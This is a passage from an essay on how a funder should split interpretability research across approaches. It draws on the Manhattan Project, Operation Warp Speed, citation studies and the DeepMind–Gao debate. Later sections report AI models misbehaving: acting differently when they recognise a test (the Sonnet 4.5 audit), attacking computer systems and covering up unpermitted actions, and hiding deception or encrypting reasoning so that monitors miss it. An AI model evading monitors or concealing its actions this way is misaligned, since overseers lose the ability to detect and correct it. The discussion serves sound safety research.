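Scientists had identified seven ways of separating uranium by 1941. In May 1942 the programme's leaders were considering five routes to bomb material, each expected to cost about $100 million, according to Scherer. James Conant, one of the leaders, argued against dropping any route yet, because this might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". He was right to doubt the early rankings. The centrifuge was one of the two favourites in December 1941, but the programme cancelled its plant less than a year later.

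The Los Alamos laboratory worked on several bomb designs at once. Its first priority was a gun that fired one piece of nuclear material into another. As a backup, a small group worked on implosion, in which explosives crush a core from all sides. An even smaller group studied a fusion bomb, which nobody expected to be ready during the war.

Most of the laboratory's effort went into a plutonium gun. In the spring of 1944, the first plutonium from a reactor underwent spontaneous fission at five times the rate of earlier samples. By July the scientists had concluded that the gun would never work, because the chain reaction would start before the two pieces of plutonium met. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reorganised it around implosion within two weeks. The team successfully tested an implosion bomb a year later.

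The small backup group mattered more than its chance of succeeding alone would suggest, because it had kept the idea alive and produced important findings, so the rest of the laboratory could join an existing effort. Similarly, in the eight-team example, a single team on an alternative would have some value even below the minimum size, if the other teams could join it quickly when the dominant method fails.

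The separation plants also departed from the simple model. By the spring of 1944, none of the methods was enriching uranium well enough. The leaders then added thermal diffusion, which they had rejected at the start, and fed its slightly enriched output into the other plants, so three competing methods became stages of one process. Lenfle's main criticism of the economic literature is that it treats parallel projects as a choice between fixed options, when managers can also combine options or add new ones. The methods could be combined because every plant produced uranium, though at different levels of enrichment. To be combined this way, interpretability methods would need a similarly simple common output, such as a shared format for features.

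A single success story is weak evidence for a strategy. The uranium gun also worked, so a programme might have succeeded by backing only uranium, though it would have failed if it had backed only the plutonium gun.

### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the American government announced Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to produce 300 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine and have the first available by January 2021. In written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2021), General Gustave Perna, the operation's chief operating officer, described a plan to back two vaccines on each of four technologies. This would protect the programme if one technology proved unsafe, ineffective or hard to manufacture.

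The operation eventually supported six vaccines using three technologies, only one of which had already produced licensed vaccines. By the end of 2020, the government had committed about $13 billion to developing, manufacturing and distributing the vaccines, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by GAO, the US government's audit office. Two vaccines received emergency authorisation that December, each with an efficacy of about 95%. Both used messenger RNA, one of the unproven technologies, so a programme that backed only the technology with the best record would have missed them.

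The operation was less successful at manufacturing. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021, far short of the goal.

The portfolio was also less diverse than the number of technologies suggests. All six vaccines taught the immune system to recognise the virus's spike protein. If immunity to the spike had not protected people, all six would probably have failed. The government spread its risk across different delivery and manufacturing methods but accepted a shared biological premise. That was a reasonable bet, but the direction assumption in interpretability is more contested.

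Some economists thought governments should have gone further. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) argue in *Preparing for a Pandemic* that buyers should pay for manufacturing capacity directly and carry most of the risk of failure. Alex Tabarrok, a co-author, writes in Marginal Revolution's *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021) that they advised high-income countries to invest at least $100 billion in total, but met "sticker shock" everywhere. Their advice follows the same logic as Scherer's rule, because ending a pandemic sooner is worth far more than one more vaccine costs.

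### What a small field without a clear test should do differently

Warp Speed and the Manhattan Project could both afford to staff each approach properly. Warp Speed's $13 billion would pay everyone in Arb Research's count $500,000 a year for almost 40 years, and Lenfle describes the Manhattan Project's resources as almost unlimited. The programmes' leaders seldom had to weaken the leading approach to pay for another, but a funder with eight teams does. The minimum size each approach needs is therefore a bigger obstacle in interpretability, and a funder should usually back fewer approaches than these cases suggest.

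Both programmes also had a clear test of success. Engineers could see whether a bomb exploded, and clinical trials could compare infections in vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Interpretability has no equivalent test of whether an explanation is right. This weakens the case for running many approaches, because the funder has to recognise the one that worked.

Suppose the funder uses the best split from the original example and must adopt one method at the deadline. There is a 63% chance that at least one method works. If the funder picks a working method only 70% of the time when one exists, its chance of adopting a working method is 44%. That is lower than the 47% it would get by putting all eight teams on the dominant method, which leaves it no choice to make at the deadline. The split is better only if the funder picks correctly at least 74% of the time.

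A better test may therefore be worth more than another approach. If the funder takes one team off the dominant method and has it build a test, perhaps using models with planted flaws, the chance that at least one approach works falls from 63% to 60%. But if the test raises the chance of picking correctly from 70% to 90%, the chance of adopting a working method rises from 44% to 54%.

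## What studies of science show about the payoff of novel work

In the eight-team example, moving a first team to an alternative approach was worthwhile if the alternative had more than about a 4% chance of ever succeeding. Nobody has measured that chance for interpretability, because too few approaches have been pursued long enough to show whether they succeed. But researchers who study science have used millions of papers and thousands of careers to measure related things, including how often unusual work succeeds, how long success takes and what scientists lose by changing subject.

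Most of these studies measure a paper's success by its citations, the number of later papers that refer to it. Citations show that other researchers noticed the work, but not that it was right or would make AI safer.

### Unusual combinations in highly cited papers

A paper's reference list gives a rough measure of its novelty. A paper that cites two journals rarely cited together probably combines ideas from fields that have little contact. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) applied this idea to 17.9 million papers. For each pair of journals, it compared how often papers cited both with how often they would if the citations were shuffled at random.

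They classed a paper as conventional if its median pair was more common than that of most other papers. They classed it as novel if at least a tenth of its pairs were rarer than chance, so a paper could be both. A "hit" was a paper among the 5% most cited after eight years. The hit rates for papers from 1990 to 2000 were:

| | Few or no unusual pairs | At least a tenth unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional overall | 5.8% | 9.1% |
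| Unconventional overall | 2.1% | 5.3% |

The most successful papers were mostly conventional but included some unusual combinations, and only 6.7% of papers fit this description. Papers that were unusual throughout did slightly worse than ordinary conventional ones. A funder could take this as a reason to prefer new approaches that use well-tested tools in one unfamiliar way. For example, natural language autoencoders aim to reconstruct activations, as sparse autoencoders do, but use text instead of a list of features.

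The measure misses radical ideas in papers with ordinary reference lists. It would also be hard to apply to interpretability, where much of the best-known work has appeared on company websites and cites other work published outside journals.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, used a stricter definition. They counted only pairs of journals that no paper had cited together since 1980 and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields:

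novelty = sum of (1 − similarity) over all new pairs

The similarity between two journals is close to 1 if papers tend to cite them alongside the same other journals, and 0 if there is no overlap. Of 661,643 papers published in 2001, 89% cited no new pairs of journals and scored zero. Wang and colleagues called the top 1% in each field highly novel. One of these papers identified an enzyme that the epilepsy drug valproic acid acts on directly. Nine of the 861 journal pairs in its reference list were new. The paper led to many studies of the drug as a cancer treatment.

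Over 15 years, highly novel papers had 57% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited in their field than papers with no new pairs, after adjusting for differences such as the number of authors. This raises the probability from 1% to only about 1.6%. Ten highly novel papers would have about a 15% chance of including at least one in the top 1%, compared with 10% for ten ordinary papers.

Highly novel papers also had 15% higher odds of being in the least cited tenth. Their citation counts therefore varied more, which helps a funder who can discard the failures and use only the best method.

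Wang and colleagues ignored any new pair that no other paper used within three years, to avoid counting trivial combinations. This also excludes serious ideas that nobody followed up, so it may make novelty look better than it is. They also tested their main results under other choices, but none of these tests could include projects that never produced a paper.

### How often a risky project must succeed

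Unpublished failures can't be observed, but Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, calculated how rare they would have to be for risky work in biomedical chemistry to be worthwhile. They built a network from 6.5 million abstracts, linking two chemicals whenever an article mentioned both. About 86% of the links in new articles repeated known ones, 12% connected known chemicals for the first time, and 2% involved a chemical new to the network.

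Articles that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, compared with 11.00 for those with a new link and 12.90 for those with a new chemical. If p is the chance that a project leads to a published article, the riskiest kind of project matches the safest in expected citations when

p(new chemical) × 12.90 = p(repeat) × 8.38

This means a new-chemical project must succeed at least 65% as often as a conservative one. A project that connects known chemicals for the first time must succeed at least 76% as often. If 90% of conservative projects lead to an article, at least 58% of new-chemical projects must do so.

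Foster and colleagues thought risky projects were unlikely to succeed that often, so they concluded that the extra citations don't make up for the extra failures. They suggest that scientists take such risks for the chance of exceptional recognition. Winners of 137 scientific prizes had indeed introduced new chemicals more often than other scientists. But the conclusion about average citations depends on a guess about the failure rate, which they could not measure from their data.

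A funder who cares about exceptional successes can do a similar calculation with the results of Wang and colleagues. If a published novel paper has a 1.6% chance of reaching the top 1% and an ordinary one has a 1% chance, novel projects produce more top papers as long as they reach publication at least 64% as often as ordinary ones. The two studies used different data and different measures of novelty, and both give a break-even point of roughly two-thirds.

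A funder can estimate the missing number from its own records. If 30 of its 40 conventional grants produced a usable result and only eight of its 20 exploratory grants did, the exploratory success rate (40%) is 53% of the conventional rate (75%), which is below the break-even point. Such a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty, but unlike a database of papers, it includes the failures.

### Recognition that comes after the deadline

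Novel papers also take longer to attract attention. Wang and colleagues found that when they counted citations over less than three years, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited. From the fourth year, highly novel papers had a clear advantage, which then grew. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show an advantage.

If the deadline has a 20% chance of arriving each year, there is a 41% chance that it is more than four years away and a 13% chance that it is more than nine. If the yearly chance is 50%, which is close to Amodei's forecast, those chances fall to 6% and 0.2%. Even if novel work does have a citation advantage, a funder who accepts that forecast will almost certainly reach the deadline before seeing it.

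How much the delay matters depends on its cause. If a method works from the start but others are slow to notice, a funder can avoid the delay by testing it directly, but early testing won't help if the method needs years of further work to become useful. Wang and colleagues think resistance from established researchers and the time needed to build on a new idea could both contribute, and citation counts can't separate the two.

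Citation patterns offer some evidence that fields resist novel work. Highly novel papers were less likely to be among the most cited in their own fields for the first seven years, and they never gained a clear advantage there. In other fields, they had 95% higher odds of being among the most cited. They also appeared in journals whose impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles, was 17% lower than for comparable papers. A funder deciding which approaches to keep after six months should therefore give little weight to early citations or prestigious venues. It could ask people outside interpretability, such as the staff who audit models before release, to judge the results.

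Interpretability may also recognise good ideas faster than the fields in these studies, as the quick spread of sparse autoencoders suggests.

Novel work is recognized slowly on average, but that doesn't mean a funder should wait indefinitely. The Scientist's *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* describes a search of 450,000 articles from 1980 that found few papers that were rarely cited for five years and then heavily cited over the next 15. If nobody has found a use for a method after five years, its supporters need a better argument than that good ideas take time.

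### The cost of changing subject

Most people who take up an untried approach will have to leave something they know well. A 2025 study in Nature by Hill and colleagues found that the further scientists moved from their previous work, the less impact their new work had, an effect they called the pivot penalty. An outside review, *Evaluation 1 of “Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology”* (2025), praised the data but raised the possibility that the rewards of pivoting come later. It also questioned the use of journals rather than fields to measure how far scientists had moved.

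*Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* estimates that when researchers' specialization rises by one standard deviation, their papers have about 26% more impact. The benefit was smaller for more experienced researchers, but specialization was not a disadvantage at any career stage in the data.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants who tried to change discipline for a PhD were at a disadvantage in admissions, even before they had much expertise or reputation to lose. A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage. This suggests that the disadvantage comes partly from evaluators' lack of trust in newcomers, which a funder could reduce by pairing newcomers with an established researcher. But admitted students who had changed discipline were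 less likely to graduate than others and no more likely to have exceptional impact.

These results seem to conflict with a study of "hot streaks", periods in which someone produces several of their most successful works close together. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, studied 20,040 scientists along with artists and film directors. They sorted each scientist's papers into topics and measured how widely the scientist spread their work in a given period:

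H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …) / log n

Here n is the number of papers and each p is the share of papers on one topic. H is 0 if all the papers are on the same topic and 1 if each is on a different one. For example, H is 0.67 for eight papers spread evenly over four topics, and 0.18 for seven papers on one topic plus one on another.

Scientists explored unusually widely before a hot streak (high H) and were unusually focused during it (low H). The chemist John Fenn's H fell from 0.55 before his hot streak to 0.25 during it, when he concentrated on the work that later won him a Nobel Prize. For scientists in general, a hot streak was 19% more likely than normal to begin when exploration gave way to focus. It was less likely than normal when scientists explored without then focusing, or focused without first exploring.

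Both findings can be true because a pivot penalty applies to individual works, while a hot streak follows a sequence of them. Suppose each paper on a familiar topic is worth 10, and the first paper on any new topic is worth 6. One new topic in four is exceptionally good, and every later paper on it is worth 20. A scientist who writes one paper on each of four new topics, including the good one, produces work worth 24 in total, compared with 40 for four papers on the familiar topic. The scientist then specializes in the good topic, where further papers carry no penalty because the topic is now familiar.

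| Papers before the deadline | Stay with the familiar topic | Try four topics, then focus on the best |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 24 |
| 5 | 50 | 44 |
| 6 | 60 | 64 |
| 12 | 120 | 184 |

In this example, exploring is worth the pivot penalties only if the scientist has time for at least six papers. The example also assumes that the scientist recognises the best topic after one paper, which is often hard. Liu and colleagues found that the topic a scientist eventually focused on was less likely to be the most recent, most cited or most popular of those explored earlier.

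The link between hot streaks and moving from exploration to focus is modest, and it doesn't prove that exploring causes success. If 10% of periods normally began a hot streak, about 12% would with that move. The study also included only people with long careers, so it missed anyone who explored, failed and left science. Still, the pattern fits a schedule in which a funder tries several approaches briefly and then moves most of its teams to one. Scientists in the study tended to work in smaller teams before a hot streak and larger ones during it.

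The penalty may be smaller for some people than for others. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive scientists switched less than average during the first 12 years of their careers and more than average after that. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) found that, among 2,094 high-energy physicists followed between 2000 and 2019, those with more varied knowledge and contacts changed their research more. A funder looking for people to try new approaches might therefore start with experienced researchers who have worked on several subjects. The evidence is weak, though, because success may have given the older scientists the freedom to switch.

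### Machine learning after 2012

The closest comparison for interpretability is machine learning. In 2012, the neural network AlexNet did far better than earlier methods at recognising images, and deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, soon displaced much of the older statistical work. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at one of the field's two leading conferences in the decade before 2013. They scored each researcher's persistence from 0 to 100 by comparing the text of their new papers with their earlier ones.

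After 2012, a researcher with ten points more persistence published about 0.28 more papers a year, but those papers ranked about 1.8 percentage points lower in citations among papers from the same conference and year. Researchers who moved furthest from their earlier work were the most likely to have papers in the top 5% or 10%. Yet when Bao and colleagues multiplied the number of papers by their citation rank, the product rose with persistence.

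A funder who wants steady improvements to existing tools has some reason to prefer researchers who persist with one line of work, while a funder who needs a single outstanding method has reason to prefer those who change direction.

The timing of the citation penalty is less favourable to change. Researchers who kept to their old subjects had almost no penalty on papers published from 2013 to 2015. The penalty appeared only afterwards and was largest in 2022. So even in one of the fastest upheavals in recent science, these researchers lost few citations for about three years. A funder with a two-year deadline could miss a similar upheaval in interpretability and hardly notice the loss before the deadline.

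Bao and colleagues also found that topics going out of fashion explained about a fifth of the penalty for persistent researchers. When they matched 926 persistent researchers with similar ones who had changed more, the persistent researchers' papers again had less impact, but only by about one percentage point, which could easily have been chance.

The study also covers a period in which deep learning succeeded and the conferences in the data increasingly favoured it. A researcher choosing in 2010 what to leave and what to take up could not have known this would happen. The results therefore provide little evidence about the value of moving to a new approach that never catches on, which is the risk a funder of interpretability takes.

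Researchers who had published the most changed least, as did those in long-standing teams. They lost the most output by changing, so changing less may have been reasonable. A funder that wants its most productive teams to explore may have to protect them from that loss, for example by judging them on something other than the number of papers while they explore.

### Large fields and AI tools

Larger fields can have more trouble adopting new ideas. In 2021, Johan Chu and James Evans analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers and found that when a field published many papers a year, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already well known. They suggest that researchers with too many papers to read fall back on familiar ones. Interpretability is tiny by comparison, with several hundred people, so the finding is more a reason to watch for this problem as the field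 grows than to assume it already exists.

Foster and colleagues found a similar preference for the familiar in biomedical chemistry. Unexplored links between chemicals outnumbered known ones by 22 to 1 in 1983 and by 188 to 1 in 2008, yet the mix of safe and risky research barely changed. Many of the unexplored links were surely not worth studying, but scientists in the field didn't seem to respond to the growing number of opportunities.

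AI may strengthen this tendency. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; later accepted by Nature) identified about 311,000 papers that used AI methods among 41.3 million in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI papers as a group covered a range of topics about 4.6% narrower than other papers did.

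Hao and colleagues measured how much ground papers covered by representing each one as a point in a mathematical space, with similar papers close together, and comparing the spread of equal-sized samples. In over 70% of subfields, papers that used AI clustered more tightly than those that didn't. The most likely reason was that scientists used AI where data were plentiful. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that researchers were working on similar problems without building on one another's results.

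*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI were more novel and more cited, although the result depended on how researchers used AI. This seems to contradict the earlier finding, but the two studies measured different things. If 20 teams in different fields all apply the same new tool to their largest dataset, each paper may contain an unusual combination while the papers together cover fewer questions. A funder should therefore check the range of questions its whole portfolio covers, as well as whether each proposal looks original.

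Hao and colleagues excluded computer science, and most of their data come from before modern language models. But interpretability researchers have the same incentive to work where measurement is easy. Anthropic's automated researchers did well on faults that came with a test. As AI takes over more of the research, approaches without good tests could therefore fall behind, even if they are just as promising.

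Researchers also disagree about whether science as a whole has become less original. In 2023, Michael Park and colleagues reported a long decline in disruptiveness across 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. A paper scores high on their index if later papers cite it without also citing its references, as though it had replaced the older work. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes the decline to flaws in the data. If a database fails to record a paper's references, no later paper can appear to cite them, and the paper gets the highest possible score as soon as anyone cites it. More such gaps in older records would create a false decline. Funders shouldn't use the supposed decline as a reason to explore more until this is settled.

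The index may be safer for comparing papers by the same researcher. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak disruption in scientific careers* (Li, Livan and Righi, 2025) found that computer scientists and physicists tended to publish their most disruptive paper in a year when their other work was also unusually disruptive. This is a modest reason to give more support to a team that has just produced something unexpected, before its idea has attracted many citations.

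### Funders that tolerate early failure

Funders influence how much risk researchers take. In 2011, the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished biologists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Hughes institute gave researchers long appointments and tolerated early failure, while NIH grants had shorter review cycles and more fixed goals. The Hughes researchers produced highly cited papers much more often and were more likely to move into new lines of work.

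The comparison is observational. The institute chose people it expected to do exceptional work, and the economists could adjust only for differences they could see. Its researchers also had more freedom and more time, so the study can't show which of these mattered most.

A funder with two years left can't offer long appointments, and its six-monthly cuts are much closer to the conditions that seemed to discourage exploration. But it can promise a team its next assignment even if the current trial fails. The team then has less reason to choose a safe project or exaggerate its results.

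Project selection can also work against novelty. Wang and colleagues describe a field experiment at a leading American medical school in which evaluators gave systematically lower scores to highly novel proposals. Bao and colleagues suggest that funding bodies adapt to a new paradigm more slowly than conferences and journals do, because their review panels and grant cycles commit them for longer. A researcher who changes early may find it easier to publish the new work than to get it funded. A funder could reserve part of its budget for exploratory proposals and rank them only against each other.

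Publishing failures may be an easier improvement. In 2015, Andrey Rzhetsky and colleagues simulated thousands of ways of exploring a network of chemical relationships like the one Foster and colleagues had studied. The cautious strategy that scientists had followed worked well when the network was young but became inefficient as it matured. Taking more risks made discovery faster, and so did publishing failed experiments. The simulation treats discovery as finding links that already exist, which fits chemistry better than it fits inventing a new method. But not repeating someone else's failure should help with both, and it helps most in a field with few people and little time.

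### Turning citations into odds

A funder using these numbers has to allow for the fact that a highly cited paper may not be useful for safety. Conventional papers with some novelty have a hit rate of 9.1%, compared with 5.8% for those without, a relative advantage of 57%. Suppose half of all hits and 2% of other papers are useful for safety. The chance that a paper is useful is then 6.4% with novelty and 4.8% without, so the advantage falls to 33%. If only a tenth of hits are useful, it falls to 11%.

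In interpretability, there is some reason to expect a large gap between how often a paper is cited and how useful it is, because each new variation on the sparse autoencoder cites earlier ones, whether or not any of them helps researchers find a dangerous model.

Suppose the funder believes from experience that a conventional project has a 10% chance of producing a usable method. Raising the odds by 57%, the increase found for highly novel papers, gives a novel project a 15% chance. If novel projects reach a result only 65% as often as conventional ones, that chance falls to about 10%. Allowing for the gap between citations and safety would lower this estimate further.

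The funder therefore has no good reason to assume that novel approaches are better bets on average. But in the eight-team example they didn't have to be, as long as they could succeed where the dominant method failed.

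## Choosing between near-term safety tasks and full understanding

Whether an approach works depends on what it is for. An auditor checking models before release would consider a steering vector successful if it exposed misbehaviour that the usual tests missed, even if nobody could explain how the model produced that behaviour. For a researcher trying to reverse-engineer the whole network, the same result would be a start at best. A funder looking for an approach that can succeed where the dominant method fails first has to decide what would count as success.

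In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced its move to near-term safety tasks. Four days later, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, published a defence of the opposing choice, pursuing full understanding.

### Google DeepMind's reasons

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team says that progress on full reverse-engineering had been disappointing, both in its own work and in others'. Sparse autoencoders were part of the disappointment. They never reconstruct a model's activations exactly, and the error shows no sign of going away. Larger autoencoders pick up concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so the error isn't just noise.

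Another obstacle is self-repair, in which the rest of a network compensates when a researcher removes one component. For example, one component might add 5 points to the correct answer's score, while a second subtracts 3 points whenever the first is active. When the first is removed, the second stops subtracting, so the score falls by only 2. The researcher would conclude that the first component matters less than half as much as it does.

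The team Neel Nanda leads thinks networks contain some readable structure that drives their most important behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also help performance. Interpretability's successes have been with the readable part, and it has made little progress on the rest. Nanda told Wiblin that the most ambitious vision he once had for the field is probably dead.

The team's case for concrete tasks depends only partly on short deadlines. The team takes seriously the possibility that powerful AI will arrive in two to five years, so it particularly values work that pays off by then. It also believes that research with frequent feedback makes more progress for the same effort, which would still be a reason to prefer concrete tasks if powerful AI were 20 years away.

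The team argues that the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good by working on a concrete safety task than on full reverse-engineering. Despite the word "pivot", the team doesn't want work on full reverse-engineering to stop, and calls it one bet among several.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's leading example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers steered the model away from recognising that it was in a test, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. Nanda also opens his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with this case.

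The best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Researchers usually make such a vector by recording a layer's activations on each prompt and taking the difference:

v = (activations on a prompt that suggests a test) − (activations on one that doesn't)

While the model runs, researchers replace the layer's activations h with h − αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength of the effect. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this method, although researchers had worked on them for years, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions for concepts.

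For Anthropic, working on Sonnet 4.5's internals had an advantage over trying to write more realistic tests. The model can recognise text written by a language model, which rules out most of the easy ways to produce such tests. The researchers needed only a very incomplete understanding of the model to gain this advantage.

The 8% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in ordinary use. It could be too low, because the steering only partly solved the problem. It could also be too high, because the vector might contain some concepts related to misalignment, and the DeepMind team points out that subtracting these could make a well-behaved model misbehave. The team doubts that this happened but says researchers need to check, for example by subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size. If those also raised the rate to about 8%, awareness of being tested would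 no longer be a good explanation for the increase.

The audit shows that a simple tool can reveal a problem in a company's tests shortly before a release. It is much weaker evidence that the same tool will work on a later model. The DeepMind team says its views come from many projects and don't depend on this one.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's team changed its priorities over the year to December 2026, and it attributes the change more to demand for its work than to disappointment. Lindsey writes that the company increasingly needs interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and deployment, and anticipate how training will affect future models.

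Some of this demand exists because reading what models write is becoming less useful. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 can leave more of its reasoning unwritten, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The rest of the near-term safety work comes from investigating incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. After such an incident, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and which details of the situation influenced it. Interpretability researchers are well placed to study both, and Lindsey's team has recently spent much of its time on these investigations.

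These are good reasons for a company that has to release and monitor models, but they apply less directly to a foundation, which has none. Anthropic's team also still does basic science, including research on how models think and how they generalise from their training, alongside its work on monitoring and investigations.

### The case for full understanding

Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, gives two main reasons to aim for full understanding even though simpler tools are useful sooner. The first is that full understanding makes problems easier to diagnose. A programmer can look for a fault by printing a few values at a time, but each experiment reveals little, and the programmer may misread it. A debugger shows the program's internal state directly and can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects the same benefit from mechanistic understanding, especially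 when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour. For example, an honest model and one pretending to be honest may give identical answers throughout a test.

The second reason is that future AI systems will probably differ a lot from current ones. If researchers know why a safety method works, they are more likely to predict whether it will keep working, or at least to notice before it fails. Gao compares using a method without that understanding to fixing software by changing settings until the fault disappears.

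Gao agrees with the DeepMind team that a field needs good feedback, but thinks that work toward full understanding can provide it. To test an explanation of a feature, researchers write down when the feature should be active, predict its activations from that description alone, and replace the real values with the predictions. If the description is right, the model should perform about as well as before. Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a circuit by replacing the values that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checking that performance doesn't fall.

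Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures Gao can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones. This leaves plenty of room for measurable progress, as Gao says, but it also means the goal is a long way off.

### Circuits in sparse models

Gao's best evidence that progress is possible comes from the sparse models described earlier, in which most weights are fixed at zero. Gao compares these models with a well-known circuit from 2022, found by researchers studying how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". That circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 channels, and it left out a whole class of other components.

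In sparse models, Gao and colleagues can explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, around 250 times fewer. A person can often fully understand one of these circuits in a day.

Gao's team also used a somewhat stricter test. To check that a circuit is complete, researchers fix everything outside it at an average value and see whether the model still shows the behaviour. In 2022 they averaged over sentences of the same type, so the fixed values could still carry some information about the task, such as the fact that the sentence contained two names. Gao's team averaged over all kinds of training text, which removes most of that information.

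The comparison still favours the sparse models, because Gao's team trained them from scratch to be interpretable, whereas the 2022 researchers had to explain a model that already existed. Randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are also much harder to understand than those in the selected circuits. The approach itself cannot scale to the leading models, but Gao hopes that researchers will find patterns in fully understood small models that make larger ones easier to study, and that they can tie a sparse model to part of an existing one.

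### Neurons that may be readable after all

Cammarata helped persuade the field that neurons were hard to read, but his newer paper, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, supports the case for full understanding. The 2020 study of InceptionV1 described a car feature that seemed to spread across several dog neurons. Cammarata now says that he and Chris Olah misread this circuit, because nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons to detect cars. He attributes the unreadable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools. In versions with ordinary architectural improvements, he finds that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

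He and his colleagues at Goodfire also estimate, from preliminary audits of the openly available language model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are still not understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure.

Many of a neuron's apparently unrelated functions have a shared history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think the network had combined these at random.

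If Cammarata is right, researchers can study a network's own neurons without first training a sparse autoencoder. That would make full understanding more attainable than the DeepMind team thought in 2025. But he calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how strong a neuron's response must be to count and on what the person judging it regards as one job.

Researchers can also understand 90% of a model's parts but much less than 90% of what it does. If a computation depends on 20 neurons, and researchers have an independent 90% chance of understanding each one, they have only a 12% chance of understanding all 20. Cammarata reports 97% for strong responses in the small samples he examined more closely, which would raise the chance to 54%.

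### Whether full understanding is attainable

In a reply to Gao, one commenter considered two meanings of full understanding and thought both were unattainable. The first is that a person holds the entire explanation in their head, but a large model contains too much detail about the world for that. The second, weaker meaning is that researchers can answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. To be certain that a model will never sabotage its user's code, for instance, a researcher would have to show that nothing anywhere in the network could override the mechanism they had found.

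The remaining option is to give answers that fall short of proof but are much more reliable than those from simpler methods. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this, but self-repair makes it hard in practice. They also wondered why anyone would still call this goal ambitious.

This is a strong objection to pursuing complete understanding, but a weak one to the research itself. The same commenter wants most of these projects to continue, because they may provide new abilities and are more likely to apply to very different future systems. A funder can avoid much of the dispute by writing a checkable goal into the grant, such as predicting how removing any one of 100 specified components will change the model's answers. A goal like "understand this model" is impossible to check.

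### Whether near-term methods have a lower ceiling

Another commenter argued that near-term methods are limited because using them teaches models to avoid detection. A company that finds a sign of deception will want to get rid of it, and training against the sign may produce models that deceive without showing that sign.

Suppose a company has 100 candidate models, ten of them deceptive, and a detector that flags eight of the ten and none of the honest ones. If the company discards the flagged models, two of the remaining 92 are deceptive. If it instead retrains the eight until the detector stops flagging them, and four become honest while four learn to hide their deception, six of the 100 are deceptive and the detector flags none of them. Retraining against the detector leaves the company worse off than using it only to choose between models.

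The commenter accepts that companies can slow the loss of detection by using a detector carefully. Full understanding might ultimately achieve more, because it would show what had gone wrong and let researchers correct the cause, and because a model might find it harder to hide from. Nobody has demonstrated this advantage on a leading model. A third commenter thought the danger could be worse than a gradual loss of detection, since an AI system might encrypt its thoughts so that monitors couldn't read them.

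All this matters only if researchers reach full understanding in time. The commenter who made the argument about ceilings thinks this is plausible because the deadline may be more than a few years away and AI could do much of the work. They would call a research programme promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, possibly with a lot of help from AI. The same programme would look like a poor choice if the deadline were two years away.

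### Planning for impact and breakthroughs

The DeepMind announcement also started an argument about whether researchers should plan for impact at all. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to choosing research by its expected impact, by comparative advantage, or by whether it will pay off within ten years. He thought this reasoning draws people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them.

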